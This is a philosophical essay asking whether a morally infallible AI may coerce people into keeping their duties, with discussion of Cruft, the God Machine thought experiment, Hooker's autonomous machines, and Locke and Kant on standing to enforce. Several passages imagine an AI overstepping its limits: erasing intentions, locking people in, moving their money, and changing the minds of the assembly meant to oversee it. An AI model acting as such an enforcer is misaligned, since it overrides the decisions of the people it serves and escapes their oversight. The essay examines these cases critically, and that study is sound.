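Setiya's view of consent suggests a solution. Holding someone's arm usually wrongs him because he hasn't consented to it. If the absence of his consent is no reason to refrain when he is violating a duty to the person who holds him, then the stranger may grab the attacker's arm without having to overcome any other objection. A claim against mental interference may not depend on consent in the same way. After the AI erases the attacker's intention, he may not object, but only because the AI has removed the state of mind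 from which he would have objected. Holding his arm leaves him able to resent it, argue about it and perhaps change his own mind. This would explain why the AI should, when it can, block an act instead of erasing the intention behind it, without implying that blocking the act is wrong.

Someone might defend mental interference by pointing out that moods, advertisements and friends already influence our decisions, so the AI merely replaces one influence with another. People often defend nudges, such as placing fruit where cafeteria customers will see it first, in the same way. Thomas Douglas argues that if this defence shows typical nudges to be morally innocuous, it shows the same of a neurochemical intervention that seems intuitively wrong. He considers two attempts to avoid this result and concludes that both fail. Anyone who can't accept the neurochemical intervention therefore has good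 reason not to rely on this defence for the AI.

### Autonomy as an objection to the first step

Defenders of a right to do wrong, such as Waldron and Enoch, can reject the argument at the start. If autonomy requires some protected freedom to choose wrongly, the wife's will deserves some respect, and Cruft has misdescribed her duty.

Cruft says there might be "twisty ways" to reconcile autonomy-based defences with his account, but he refers readers to Bolinger's arguments against them. One way would be to treat a self-directed life as an independent value, like political equality. Others would then leave the wife alone because of how being forced would affect her life as a whole, not because tonight's decision deserves respect. This keeps the definition intact but makes it less informative. If defenders of autonomy can restate each objection as an appeal to a separate value, Cruft's first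 step rules out very little.

Cruft anticipates the worry that his account makes duties "small", meaning that they matter less in practice than one might expect. He replies that liberal morality normally gives some weight to a person's will, whatever she has decided, but gives none to a will contrary to duty. He also thinks duties affect people's attitudes even when nobody may use force. If a man's lover has a duty to be faithful and isn't, he owes no respect to that choice when deciding how to respond. In a looser relationship, where she had only a reason to stick by him, he should respect her choice as "their mistake to make".

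This is difficult to settle by appealing to the definition. If a duty is a reason that silences a contrary will, we can't infer that the wife's will counts for nothing from the fact that she has a duty, because we would need to know that her will counts for nothing before we could know that she has the duty. Someone who is certain that her will counts may conclude that she has no duty in Cruft's sense, or that his definition is wrong. Setiya's definition of wrongness leads to the same difficulty, because it also includes the absence of a right. If we grant that the AI knows what is wrong, we also grant that it knows which acts people have no right to do, which defenders of a right to do wrong would not readily accept.

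Cases where only the will is at stake provide better evidence. Suppose the AI uses the spell to make a man hand over a spare sheet of paper he has promised to someone. Now suppose he never promised it, and the AI makes him hand it over because that would be kind. He seems to have a small complaint in the second case, and it is much harder to find one in the first. This contrast supports Cruft. But so little depends on a sheet of paper that a faint complaint would be easy to miss, and Waldron is concerned with choices that shape a person's life. We could agree with Cruft about the sheet of paper and still think that the wife's decision deserves some respect.

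### Which others may intervene

The second step of the argument is that the AI is one of the "others" to whom a person's refusal gives no reason to hold back. Cruft admits that his account doesn't settle who these others are, only that there must be at least one. For the duty not to murder, he thinks they include everybody. They need not include the person to whom someone owes the duty, since people owe duties to babies, who can't enforce anything.

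The group allowed to enforce a duty may sometimes be quite small. Cruft tentatively suggests that if a man decides not to take out a pension, people who love him might be allowed to make him do it for his own sake. It doesn't follow that a stranger could do the same.

Setiya's two papers give different answers to this question. His test for wrongness concerns any outsider, so if the affair is morally wrong, the AI could apparently use the spell without infringing the wife's rights. His reciprocity claim concerns only the person who holds the right, so it has implications for what a creditor may do to his debtor but not for what an AI may do to the debtor on the creditor's behalf.

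A defender of the AI can point out that the gap hardly matters for assault, because if everybody may stop an attacker, it would be strange to exclude the one agent that can do it without hurting him. For other duties, the AI needs some ground for intervening beyond knowing what people owe. Perhaps the wife's refusal to stay in should carry no weight with her husband, whom she promised to be faithful to. But if the AI isn't among the relevant others, her refusal still gives it a reason to leave the door unlocked.

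## Machines designed to prevent wrongdoing

Setiya uses the spell only to isolate a question, but philosophers have also described machines that would do something similar to whole populations. Some philosophers who imagined one such machine count any interference with freedom as a loss, even when it stops a murderer, and ask whether preventing the crime justifies that loss. A different theory of machine ethics holds that the interference doesn't violate a wrongdoer's autonomy, because a wrongdoer has none.

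### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined a computer that reads everyone's intentions and blocks the worst of them. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, explain that the machine monitors all of everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. When a man is about to decide to kill someone, or has just decided to, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea.

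The machine blocks only gravely immoral acts, such as murder, torture and rape, and people can still steal small sums and evade their taxes. Its inventors chose this high threshold because they think interfering with someone's freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

The God Machine's inventors don't claim that it would make anyone a better person. It doesn't change people's motives, so a sadist whom it stops a hundred times is still a sadist. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, by contrast, Persson and Savulescu (2011) had argued that we should look for biological ways to improve people morally, because humans can now wipe out life on Earth and moral education probably won't be enough to prevent it. The machine's inventors doubt that anyone will ever build it. They use it to find out whether the horror most people feel at the idea has any rational basis.

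They give several reasons for accepting the loss of freedom. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their observation that the law already forbids serious crimes, so the machine only makes impossible what people weren't free to do. If this is a loss, they think the absence of victims outweighs it. They admit that the machine goes further than the law, since a person can break a law and risk the punishment. But they deny that it would turn people into slaves, because laws restrict freedom too, and citizens of a decent state keep so much of it that nobody would call them slaves.

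They also say that a right to autonomy doesn't include a right to commit atrocities. This is a different kind of reason, because if the murderer has no right to kill, there may be nothing to weigh against stopping the murder. But nobody has a right to steal a wallet either, so the same reason would let the machine stop petty thieves. Only weighing the harm of the crime against the harm of interfering explains why the machine leaves them alone.

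Weighing the badness of interference against the harm it prevents does little to protect the unfaithful wife. Suppose changing one decision has a badness of 5, a stolen wallet does 3 units of harm, and an affair that ends a marriage does 200. The machine should then ignore the thief and make the wife forget her lover. Infidelity isn't one of the inventors' examples, and they could reply that interfering in someone's intimate life is far worse than interfering with a theft, which seems plausible. But they would then have to explain why a choice about intimate life matters so much even when it is wrong, as Waldron tried to do.

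A machine that blocks intentions has to read them, and many people would object to having their intentions read. Persson and Savulescu answer that an omniscient God would also know everyone's thoughts, yet nobody complains that God violates their privacy, so perhaps people have no right to privacy. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, denies that God and such a right conflict. In any case, the comparison applies only to believers, since someone who has never accepted an all-seeing God can consistently object to an all-seeing computer.

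### The freedom to fall

The God Machine was a response to an objection by the philosopher John Harris. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) quotes God's line in Milton's *Paradise Lost* that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks that even God couldn't have made falling impossible and still left people free. In his view, a person who knows what is good still has to choose it, and she shows no virtue in doing it if she can't choose anything else. He is happy for parents, schools and laws to give people reasons not to do wrong, but he worries about any measure that makes wrongdoing impossible.

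Some ways of improving people's conduct avoid this objection. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Thomas Douglas argues that a treatment could reduce a person's emotional biases, or her temptation to act against her own sincere judgement, without restricting her freedom to be immoral. The God Machine does restrict that freedom, because it works by taking the immoral option away.

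They rely instead on a kind of case the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. In a case of this kind, a woman weighs the reasons for and against an act and decides to do the right thing. She doesn't know that a device in her brain would have made her decide that way if she had been about to decide otherwise. The device never switches on. She could not have decided wrongly, yet she seems to deserve as much praise as anyone without the device, because she decided for the same reasons. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for what they do even when they couldn't have done anything else. The God Machine resembles such a device in everybody's head, and it stays idle for people who never think of killing anyone.

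Harris replied that the woman is like someone who doesn't know that the room she is in is locked, and who therefore isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu accept the comparison but say that if she believes she could leave and decides to stay, she stays freely. They add a case in which she has no idea whether the door is locked and doesn't check, because she wants to stay anyway. They think it would be odd if whether she stays freely depended on a lock that she freely chose not to try.

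Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers that people can lose a freedom without noticing. He cites John Locke's example of a man who stays voluntarily in a locked room but is not at liberty to leave. Suppose officials secretly cancel a woman's passport, and she never tries to travel again. Suppose the God Machine swaps sugar pills for the painkillers that a seriously ill man has saved in case he wants to end his life, and he dies without reaching for them. Or suppose it erases Harris's own Italian while he sleeps, and he never has occasion to speak it again. He thinks all these people have clearly suffered a loss.

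The two sides seem to be right about different things. Frankfurt's case is about credit, and it challenges the claim that nobody can be virtuous without being able to do wrong. The passport and painkiller examples are about options. A woman can deserve full credit for staying in the room even if she has lost the option of leaving, so the machine may deprive people of something even if it never stops them.

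How much a person loses when an option is removed depends on what the option was worth. A passport, a language and control over one's own death are all worth having, but it is harder to say what a woman loses if she can no longer torture a child and never wanted to. Persson and Savulescu quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who tells a story about parents abusing their small daughter and asks why anyone should learn good and evil if it takes such suffering. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, thinks that an Aristotelian reading of the freedom to fall may help Harris against the God Machine argument, but says that critics would still have to explain why that freedom is worth more than the moral conduct they would give up for it.

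The option of being unfaithful seems more like the passport than like the option of torturing a child. Even if a wife has never considered an affair, she and her husband may both care that only her own choice keeps her faithful.

Harris also objects that nobody under the machine could learn from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from smaller wrongs, such as petty theft. This is a good defence of the God Machine, but not of an AI that enforced *every* duty, because people would have no smaller wrongs to learn from.

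Harris also argued that anyone who agrees with Frankfurt must give up the principle that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu answered that the principle requires only that people can do what they ought to do, not that they can also do the opposite. If a woman ought to stay in the locked room, she can do so. On this view, people living under the God Machine still have a duty not to murder, because they are able to refrain.

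Frankfurt's example also depends on the woman knowing nothing about the device. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, points out that people living under the God Machine would know it was there. He argues that they therefore could not give each other, or themselves, proper moral praise for abstaining from terrible crimes. The forgetting makes this worse, because a man who can't remember ever wanting to kill his brother doesn't know whether he is gentle or whether the machine erased the wish.

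### Power over people it never stops

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, thinks this debate about options overlooks the question of who has power over whom. He borrows the political philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master could thwart all his plans but never does. Most people think the slave is still unfree, because he is subject to the master's power. Sparrow argues that everyone under the God Machine is unfree for the same reason. The techniques that stop a murderer could also control any other decision, so the machine removes all of people's freedom, not just their freedom to do wrong.

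He also explains why moral education differs from biomedical intervention, even if both leave the brain in the same state. A teacher who gives reasons owes the pupil a justification, and the pupil's counterargument may change the teacher's mind. Someone who alters the pupil's brain treats him as an object to work on, and the only question is whether the method works. The God Machine also works without any exchange of reasons.

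The AI in our scenario may seem safer than Pettit's master, who is kind for now but might change. The AI acts only on correct morality, so it will never use its power to block an innocent plan. Sparrow could reply that guaranteeing the master's kindness wouldn't free the slave, who would still live as he liked only because someone else let him. This reply is hard to weigh when the guarantee is perfect, because no actual slave has ever had such a guarantee.

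But the objection applies whether or not the AI ever stops anyone. An AI that had the same abilities but let every murder happen would dominate people just as much. So Sparrow gives us a reason to avoid creating such an AI or to bring its power under human control, but he doesn't give an AI that already exists a reason to stand by while a man attacks a stranger.

In reply to Harris's question about how anyone could regulate or challenge the machine, Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly and decide which borderline acts it should block. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would be on a permanent list of blocked acts, and others would be on a permanent list of permitted ones. If members of the assembly were about to change either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. The list of permitted acts gives people some security,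 which the slave lacks. But the assembly doesn't really control the machine if the machine can change members' minds when they are about to vote to change the lists.

Harris doubts that anyone could trust the machine. It would have to think for itself to make the necessary moral distinctions, and it might then conclude that the pleasures of sight and sex lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. Sparrow asks why people who are too wicked to handle their existing technology would use this one well, and expects authoritarian governments to find it useful for making their citizens docile. These are probably the best reasons not to try to build a God Machine, but they don't apply to an AI whose moral knowledge and good conduct we have assumed.

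### Hooker's autonomous machine

Hooker (2018) argues in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that a superintelligent machine with real autonomy would respect other agents' autonomy, because failing to do so would make its own reasoning incoherent. Nobody has to set a threshold for such a machine.

Hooker calls behaviour autonomous if we can explain it both by the mechanism that caused it and by the agent's reasons for it. A mosquito's bite has only the first kind of explanation, but a household robot's behaviour might have both. Suppose the robot leaves the dishes unwashed and, when its owner asks why, explains that its joints are beginning to rust and that its mechanic told it to stay away from water. If such conversations are routine, the owner can reasonably regard the robot as an agent, even if he knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

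The reasons must be coherent, but they don't have to be good. Hooker thinks that anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an act must accept that they justify it for everyone they apply to. A man who lies because it is convenient is therefore adopting a policy of convenient lying for everyone. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve his purpose. His reasons contradict themselves, so they can't explain what he did. Hooker concludes that his lie was mere behaviour and not an action.

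The same reasoning leads to a duty to respect autonomy. If I interfere with your plans for certain reasons, I endorse your interfering with mine whenever you have those reasons, and so I decide both to carry out my plans and not to. The resulting *principle of autonomy* forbids an agent to adopt a plan that it must rationally believe is inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan. These plans are conditional. A woman who crosses the road to catch a bus plans to cross if no car is coming, so a bystander who drags her out of the path of a car she hasn't seen doesn't violate her autonomy.

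The principle protects only *ethical* plans. The argument for allowing force against wrongdoers goes roughly like this:

1. Behaviour is an action only if coherent reasons can explain it.
2. Unethical behaviour has no coherent reasons.
3. So unethical behaviour is not action.
4. Interference violates an agent's autonomy only if it conflicts with the agent's actions or plans of action.
5. So preventing unethical behaviour, and nothing else, violates nobody's autonomy.

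The words "and nothing else" express Hooker's requirement that interference be minimal. If a man is about to mug someone, a passer-by may grab his arm. But if he is about to falsify his tax form, nobody may tie him up and gag him, because that would also stop him from doing many ethical things. Someone could instead tip off the government, or hide the form so that he can't post it. Hiding it may be wrong because it is deceptive, but Hooker says it doesn't violate the man's autonomy.

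People can seldom be so precise, and Hooker allows them to go further when the wrongdoer has implicitly consented. A householder may tie up a burglar who is wrecking her house if she has to believe that he would tie her up for wrecking his. She is carrying out a plan that he has already adopted, with the roles reversed. The plan must be coherent, and tying him up must not break any other ethical principle.

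Justifying force by implied consent strangely gives a pacifist burglar more protection than an ordinary one, because the householder can't rely on the consent of someone who would never tie anyone up. Similarly, an AI would be allowed to lock up a jealous wife who would lock up her own husband in the same situation, but not a tolerant wife who wouldn't. Whether people would use force themselves seems relevant to whether they can complain when it is used on them, but it can't fully explain when others may restrain them.

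The third step is the hardest to believe. A mugger waits in a dark street because he wants money and expects someone with a full wallet to walk past. That explains his behaviour very well, even if he couldn't will that everybody do the same. Hooker accepts that his theory leaves little room for holding people responsible, and thinks we should concentrate on giving them incentives to behave ethically. That may be sensible policy, but the mugger still seems to have done something, in a way he wouldn't have if he had hiccupped.

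Even if the third step is true, the conclusion may justify less enforcement than it seems to, because interference that violates nobody's autonomy in Hooker's sense can still wrong someone for another reason. A hiccup, for example, isn't an action either. But if a stranger used a machine to stop a woman's hiccup without asking her, she could object that the stranger had no right to tamper with her body, even if the machine affected nothing else.

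But an enforcer doesn't need his theory of action. Cruft can admit that the mugger acts but deny that the mugger's decision deserves respect. Both views then raise the question of what protects people from an enforcer that can stop a wrong act without affecting anything else.

### What a precise machine could prevent

Hooker says that even machines more intelligent than we are won't take over and oppress humans, because doing so would violate human autonomy. But his own examples suggest that a precise enough machine could control much of what people do without violating their autonomy in his sense.

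Hooker describes a household robot that wrecks the living-room furniture between chores. Its owner can install a fix that interrupts it whenever it starts on the furniture, and Hooker counts this as minimal interference because the robot carries on with everything else. He is discussing what people may do to robots, but the God Machine would do much the same to people, and his principle of autonomy does not distinguish between the two cases.

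Nobody may tie up the tax cheat, because the ropes would stop him from making dinner and phoning his mother as well as from lying. An AI could be more precise and hold his pen still whenever he began to write a false figure. That would prevent only the lie, so it would meet Hooker's requirement.

The same reasoning applies to the wife. She wants to have an affair and wants her husband to go on trusting her. If everyone with her reasons had affairs, spouses would no longer trust each other and her plan would fail, so it seems as incoherent as the convenient lie. Locking the front door would still go too far, because it would also stop her from buying milk or visiting her sister. But the AI could let her go anywhere except her lover's flat. She would then have no complaint based on her autonomy, since the AI would have prevented only the affair.

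The AI would also be free to do much else. Hooker thinks people must promote each other's happiness, subject to the other constraints of morality. If a rich man ought to give away 6,000 but intends to keep it, an AI that transferred exactly that amount would seem to prevent only his failure to give.

Kant's test doesn't become more permissive in this way. A more precise machine can remove a hindrance to outward freedom with less force, but its precision doesn't turn other conduct into a hindrance. So the test still protects the rich man, however exactly the AI calculates the sum, and the man who is rude to people in a railway carriage. The contrast is weaker for the wife, because Kant allowed people to bring back a spouse who had left.

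Hooker can reply that respect for autonomy isn't the only requirement. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) focuses on generalization, utility maximization and respect for autonomy, and treats such principles as sources of necessary conditions for an act to be right. So an intervention that respects autonomy might still be wrong because it does more harm than good, or because the enforcer's reasons don't generalize.

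Neither of these conditions is much of an obstacle to a superior agent. If the affair would cause a lot of misery and the AI can prevent it painlessly, preventing it seems to increase utility, unless enforcement on this scale does serious harm itself. As for generalization, it would be disastrous if everybody stopped others whenever they thought they saw a wrong, but the AI's reason is that it *knows* the act is wrong and can stop it without affecting anything else. If everyone with that reason acted on it, the only enforcers would be agents as capable as the AI.

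Hooker says that ethical machines wouldn't oppress us, but he can promise only that they wouldn't stop us from doing anything ethical. People who could no longer tell a convenient lie or keep money they ought to give away might well call that oppression. He also says that ethics puts fairly modest constraints on a machine, so designers could give it whatever personality they liked, presumably including a strong preference for leaving people alone. But then the designers' choice, not the machine's autonomy, would protect people.

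### Whether a moral AI would be safe

Hooker thinks an ethical machine would be good to live with. The philosopher William D'Alessandro is less confident. In *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that an AI can be moral without being safe, and vice versa. He also argues that standard deontological theories, which give people duties and constraints that don't depend only on results, wouldn't make an advanced AI especially safe, though they seem a natural choice for a harmless one. When morality and safety conflict, he argues, we should prefer safety. The AI in our scenario never does wrong, but it might still do things to us that we would very much like to prevent.

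In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022), Marcus Arvan argues that machines that apply moral rules without understanding them as we do are likely to behave inhumanely, while machines that correct some human moral errors could magnify others. He thinks machines with a moral psychology like ours would probably repeat our failures. They would also have interests and wills of their own, and might be entitled to the same rights as people. Humans and machines would then have to work out how much control each could have over the other, even if the machines knew exactly what everyone ought to do.

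Developers of current AI models don't want them to act as moral enforcers. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists enforcing laws or morality among the goals that an assistant must not pursue for their own sake, and gives vigilantism as an example. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. Claude may object to something it thinks is wrong, or decline to help with it, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes stop Claude from doing something good.

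Anthropic's main reason is that humans can't yet verify whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust, and Anthropic expects to give Claude more independence as trust grows. That reason wouldn't apply to an AI whose moral knowledge was beyond doubt. The rule about people's own purview might still apply, but that depends on whether deceiving a husband is within his wife's purview.

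## Who may enforce a duty

Suppose that deceiving a husband is not within his wife's purview, and that somebody may therefore make her keep her promise to him. It doesn't follow that the AI may, because a duty can be enforceable by some people and not others. When a man stops paying for his car, for example, a bailiff with a court order may take it away, but his neighbour may not, even if she has read the loan agreement and knows exactly what he owes.

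Standing to enforce a duty also differs from authority to create one. A council that bans parking on a street gives drivers a new duty, and a traffic warden who tows a car only enforces it. Eskens points out that someone who demands compliance with a duty needn't be creating a new one. The AI only enforces existing duties, so it needs standing but not the authority to make rules.

Cruft leaves open who may make someone do their duty. Locke and Kant gave opposite answers to the closely related question of who may enforce people's rights when there is no government.

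### Locke's executive right

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke describes people living without a government, in what he calls a state of nature. They still have a law, because reason teaches them not to harm each other's "life, health, liberty, or possessions". Locke thinks that everyone may enforce this law, including people whom the offence didn't affect. He argues roughly like this:

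1. The law of nature would be in vain if nobody in the state of nature had the power to enforce it.
2. So somebody has that power.
3. People are naturally equal, and nobody has jurisdiction over anyone else.
4. So if one person may enforce the law, everyone may.

The first premise is doubtful, since a law that nobody may enforce can still guide people who want to act well. Many people think duties of gratitude are unenforceable in this way. But Locke has another argument that doesn't depend on this premise. English courts punish foreigners for crimes they commit in England, although Parliament has no authority over people who never joined English society. Locke concludes that the courts must be using a power that every human being has by nature. Someone could reply that a visitor accepts English law by coming to England, but this is less convincing if he was shipwrecked there.

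Locke limits the power to punish to what reparation and restraint require. Punishment must be proportionate to the offence, and severe enough to make offending "an ill bargain".

Locke expects the objection that people who judge their own cases will favour themselves and their friends, and that anger will make them punish others too harshly. He accepts this and thinks government is the proper remedy. But an AI that acted only on correct morality would show no favouritism and would never punish in anger, so this reason for leaving enforcement to a government would not apply to it.

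Locke's remarks about absolute monarchs raise a further difficulty. He complains that their subjects must submit to whatever they do, "whether led by reason, mistake or passion". If he were worried only about bad judgement, it would be odd to include reason. He prefers the state of nature partly because a person who judges wrongly there is answerable to the rest of mankind. People would have no way to question an overwhelmingly powerful AI, control it or hold it to account, even if it never made a mistake.

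The argument from equality also doesn't obviously apply to an AI. Locke thinks people are equal because they are creatures of "the same species and rank", with the same faculties, and the AI is neither human nor our equal in ability. This difference doesn't give the AI jurisdiction over us, because Locke thinks only a clear appointment by God could set one person above another. But his argument gives the right to enforce the law of nature to equals, so it doesn't give that right to an AI that isn't one of them.

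A follower of Locke could answer that anyone bound by the law of nature may enforce it. The AI would then have the same right to enforce it as an ordinary passer-by, despite its superiority.

### Kant's objection to one-sided enforcement

Kant derived the right to coerce from the idea of right itself, but he didn't think people could properly enforce all their rights on their own judgement. Even if they were all well disposed, he argued, each would do what seemed right to him, whatever the others thought. So they need a public will, which makes and enforces laws in everyone's name. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*, stresses that Kant's objection, unlike Locke's, doesn't depend on bias or ignorance. It applies "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be".

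If two farmers, Ruth and Tom, live without a state and agree about who owns which field, Kant thinks Ruth has no enforceable duty to keep off Tom's field without a guarantee that he will keep off hers. Keeping off without that guarantee would leave her own field at his mercy. Tom may be perfectly decent, but Ruth doesn't have to assume that he is. If Tom forces her off land that he isn't occupying, he is merely imposing his will on hers. A public authority solves this problem by giving both farmers the same guarantee.

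An AI that reliably stopped all trespassing would seem to give the farmers that guarantee too. Ripstein would answer that people who give in to a private person's threats serve that person's purposes, which isn't true of people who obey a publicly authorised threat. This answer is weaker against an AI that has no purposes of its own and only wants the farmers to respect each other's rights.

Kant's objection is stronger when the farmers disagree in good faith about where the boundary runs. Suppose the AI knows that it runs past the old oak and tells them so. On Ripstein's account, this doesn't end the dispute, because public standards do more than reveal rights that are already fully settled. Somebody has to judge how general rules apply to particular fields, and one person's judgement doesn't bind another. The highest court can make mistakes, but its decision is final because the public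 has authorised it to decide for everyone. An AI would lack that authorisation even if it never made a mistake.

A retired referee in the stands may see a foul more clearly than the referee on the pitch, but she can't award a penalty. She could tell the match referee what she saw, and an AI could similarly advise a court. A legislature could also appoint the AI to enforce certain laws. Kant would probably object if the AI also made those laws and settled disputes about them, because he gives these powers to separate branches of government.

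In a 1784 lecture course, Kant had said that people would not need a civil society if they all had the same insight into right and the same good will. This exception would not have authorised one wise AI among ordinary people, since everyone had to meet the condition. By 1797 he had dropped it. According to *The Postulate of Public Right*, he treats the claim that people can have rightful relations only under a civil constitution as a postulate of practical reason. That leaves little room to make an exception for an unusually good enforcer.

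### An attack in progress

A Lockean can reply that the referee comparison fails when someone is in danger. If one player starts strangling another, anyone may pull him off. If a man attacks a woman on a mountain path, far from any court, it would be absurd to tell her to wait for a public will before she defends herself. Later in the *Second Treatise*, Locke mentions a natural power to protect one's life, liberty and property from attack, as well as the power to judge and punish offenders.

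Kant can accept much of this reply. Ripstein explains that the problem of guarantees doesn't arise when people defend their own bodies, or things they are holding, because such force is purely protective. The woman may therefore fight off her attacker. It is less clear that a passer-by may help her, since Ripstein says this innate right allows people to interfere with others only to protect themselves. Presumably she could ask the passer-by for help, and he would then be acting on her right, but she can't ask if she is unconscious.

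Hirsch's reading of Kant in *Legal Coercion as a Moral Problem* avoids this difficulty. On that reading, nobody needs a special entitlement to stop an attacker's blow, so the AI may hold back the attacker's arm even if it has no official position.

Compelling people with threats is different from stopping a blow. Hirsch says that someone who does this acts as an external legislator, who declares a duty and attaches an incentive to it. On this view, an AI that announced penalties for every kind of assault would be acting as a legislator.

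Locke and Kant disagree more sharply about property. Suppose the woman has hung her coat on a branch and a man walks off with it. Locke would let her take it back by force, but on Ripstein's reading of Kant this would be another one-sided use of force. Locke's view is easier to believe here, because it would be strange for the thief to complain that nobody had guaranteed the safety of his own coat. A Kantian can reply that this assumes the coat is hers, but often there is no real doubt about that.

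### Duties that only some people may enforce

Locke thinks that anyone may punish an offender, but that only the injured person has a right to compensation. A magistrate may pardon the crime, but he can't cancel what the offender owes the victim. Other people may help the victim recover it. Ripstein similarly argues that only the parties to a contract have standing to enforce it. Even when there are courts, an injured person has to bring her own case, because it is up to her whether to insist on her rights.

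Suppose Paul has borrowed 200 from Nadia and promised to repay her on Friday. On Friday he has the money but would rather spend it. Nadia hasn't released him from the debt, but she is inclined to let him keep the money for another month. If the AI transfers the 200 to her account, it is right about what Paul owes, but it has made a decision that was Nadia's to make. Cruft counts consent and forgiveness among the ways people can cancel duties. Even if the AI can predict that Nadia will forgive the debt next week, or knows that she would be wise to collect it now, the decision is still hers.

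Paul has a complaint too, although it may seem petty. He had no right against Nadia to keep the money, but he may still have had one against everybody else. If Nadia asks the AI to collect the debt, this complaint largely disappears, unless she should have gone to court first.

A request can therefore give the AI standing, but only to do what the requester may do herself. Ripstein says a private association has only the powers its members transfer to it, and the same should be true of an AI that acts for someone. If a husband may not lock the front door to keep his wife faithful, he can't authorise the AI to lock it.

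An enforcer also doesn't gain standing just because it would act for the good of the person a duty is meant to benefit. Cruft mentions Joseph Raz's example of child benefit, which the British state owes to parents although it pays the money for their children's sake. An AI wouldn't be entitled to claim the payments even if it would spend the money more wisely than the parents.

Families also show the appeal of Barry and McTernan's second strategy, on which duties differ in who may enforce them and how. A mother may keep her son at home until he apologises to his sister for breaking her bicycle. A neighbour may not, even if he is a child psychologist who understands the quarrel better than the mother does. She has standing to enforce her son's duty because she is responsible for bringing him up. The neighbour's expertise may be a good reason for her to ask his advice, but it doesn't make him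 responsible for the boy.

Outsiders may still intervene in a family sometimes. If the boy is holding his sister's head under water, the man next door may pull him away without asking anyone.

### What superiority adds

A superior agent would be very good at staying within the limits on enforcement. Locke says an enforcer may go only as far as "calm reason and conscience dictate", and an AI could judge where that limit lies better than any of us. Suppose a passer-by could stop an attacker only by dislocating his shoulder, while the AI could stop him without injuring him. If the AI is ready to act, the passer-by's force isn't necessary, so he should hold back.

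The AI's superiority can therefore settle which of several permitted enforcers should act, but only if the AI is one of them. An AI that could repossess a car without damaging it would still need the lender's request or a court's order.

Ripstein holds that no private person may force another to do what he *would* agree to unless he *has* agreed. On this view, an infallible enforcer could not justify using force by arguing that any reasonable person would agree to have it. The principle seems right in ordinary cases. A man might gladly sell his old bicycle for 10,000, but nobody may take it from his shed and leave the money. Perhaps a guess about what someone would accept is enough when he is unconscious and needs help, but the AI could ask most of the people it would force, because they are awake.

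The AI has a better argument from necessity. If a serious wrong is about to happen and nobody else can prevent it, the AI's ability to prevent it may be enough to give it standing. But it would have that standing because it was there and could help, not because it was wiser than the attacker. A frail old man who was the only person near the alarm button would have standing for the same reason.

### The assault and the drowning child

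Cruft thinks any member of the moral community may enforce the duty not to murder. The duty not to assault a stranger seems no different. If the AI belongs to that community, it may restrain the attacker. On Hirsch's reading, it may do so even if it doesn't belong.

Once the attack is over, Locke would let anyone in a state of nature punish the attacker, but he says that a magistrate has the common right of punishing "put into his hands". In a country with courts, an AI that held the attacker until the police arrived would be doing what any passer-by may do, but if it went on to fine him, it would be taking over the magistrate's job.

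Unlike Nadia, the drowning child can't be expected to decide whether to insist on her rights or to choose someone to act for her. If she has a right to the bather's help, enforcing it wouldn't take a decision away from her. It would also be strange to let only certain people push the bather in, since she may die before they arrive.

Locke supports this conclusion more than one might expect. He thinks people ought to preserve the rest of mankind as much as they can when their own preservation isn't at stake, so the bather breaks the law of nature by staying on the shore. But Locke allows one person to harm another only for reparation or restraint, and pushing the bather into the water doesn't clearly count as either. A Lockean could still defend the push, because Locke bases the right to punish on a more general right to preserve mankind.

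On Kant's view, the bather hinders nobody's freedom, so the AI could force the bather to help only if a public law required rescue and permitted the AI to enforce it.

On either view, the AI is in much the same position as an ordinary passer-by. It may push the bather in if a passer-by may, but only on the rare occasions when it can't pull the child out itself. Being gentler, or knowing for certain that the bather ought to go in, doesn't give the AI a permission that a passer-by lacks.

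## When a person who is forced may resist

According to the argument that the AI must sometimes hold back, the people it wrongs may resist, within limits that the argument doesn't specify. A woman who punches her kidnapper has a defence, but a man who punches a passer-by for restraining him from attacking a stranger does not. The case is harder if the AI takes a man's property because a hundred people will die otherwise, since this goes against his rights but may still be the right thing to do.

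If a duty is enforceable and the enforcer has standing, the person who has the duty is liable to necessary and proportionate force and may not resist it. If the duty is unenforceable, force ordinarily violates the person's rights, and the person may resist proportionately. Philosophers disagree about whether people may resist an enforcer who is justified in overriding their rights.

### Liability, necessity and proportionality

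The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a jealous man who is trying to kill someone. The victim can survive only by killing him with a grenade, and may do so. The attacker is *liable* to this harm, which means that in these circumstances he has no right against being killed, so he can't complain, demand compensation or fight back.

A different justification applies when an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his right to life, but the engineer overrides it because five deaths would be so much worse than one. Philosophers call this a *lesser-evil* justification. Because the workman keeps his right, the good has to be much greater than the harm, and many people think someone owes compensation for the harm.

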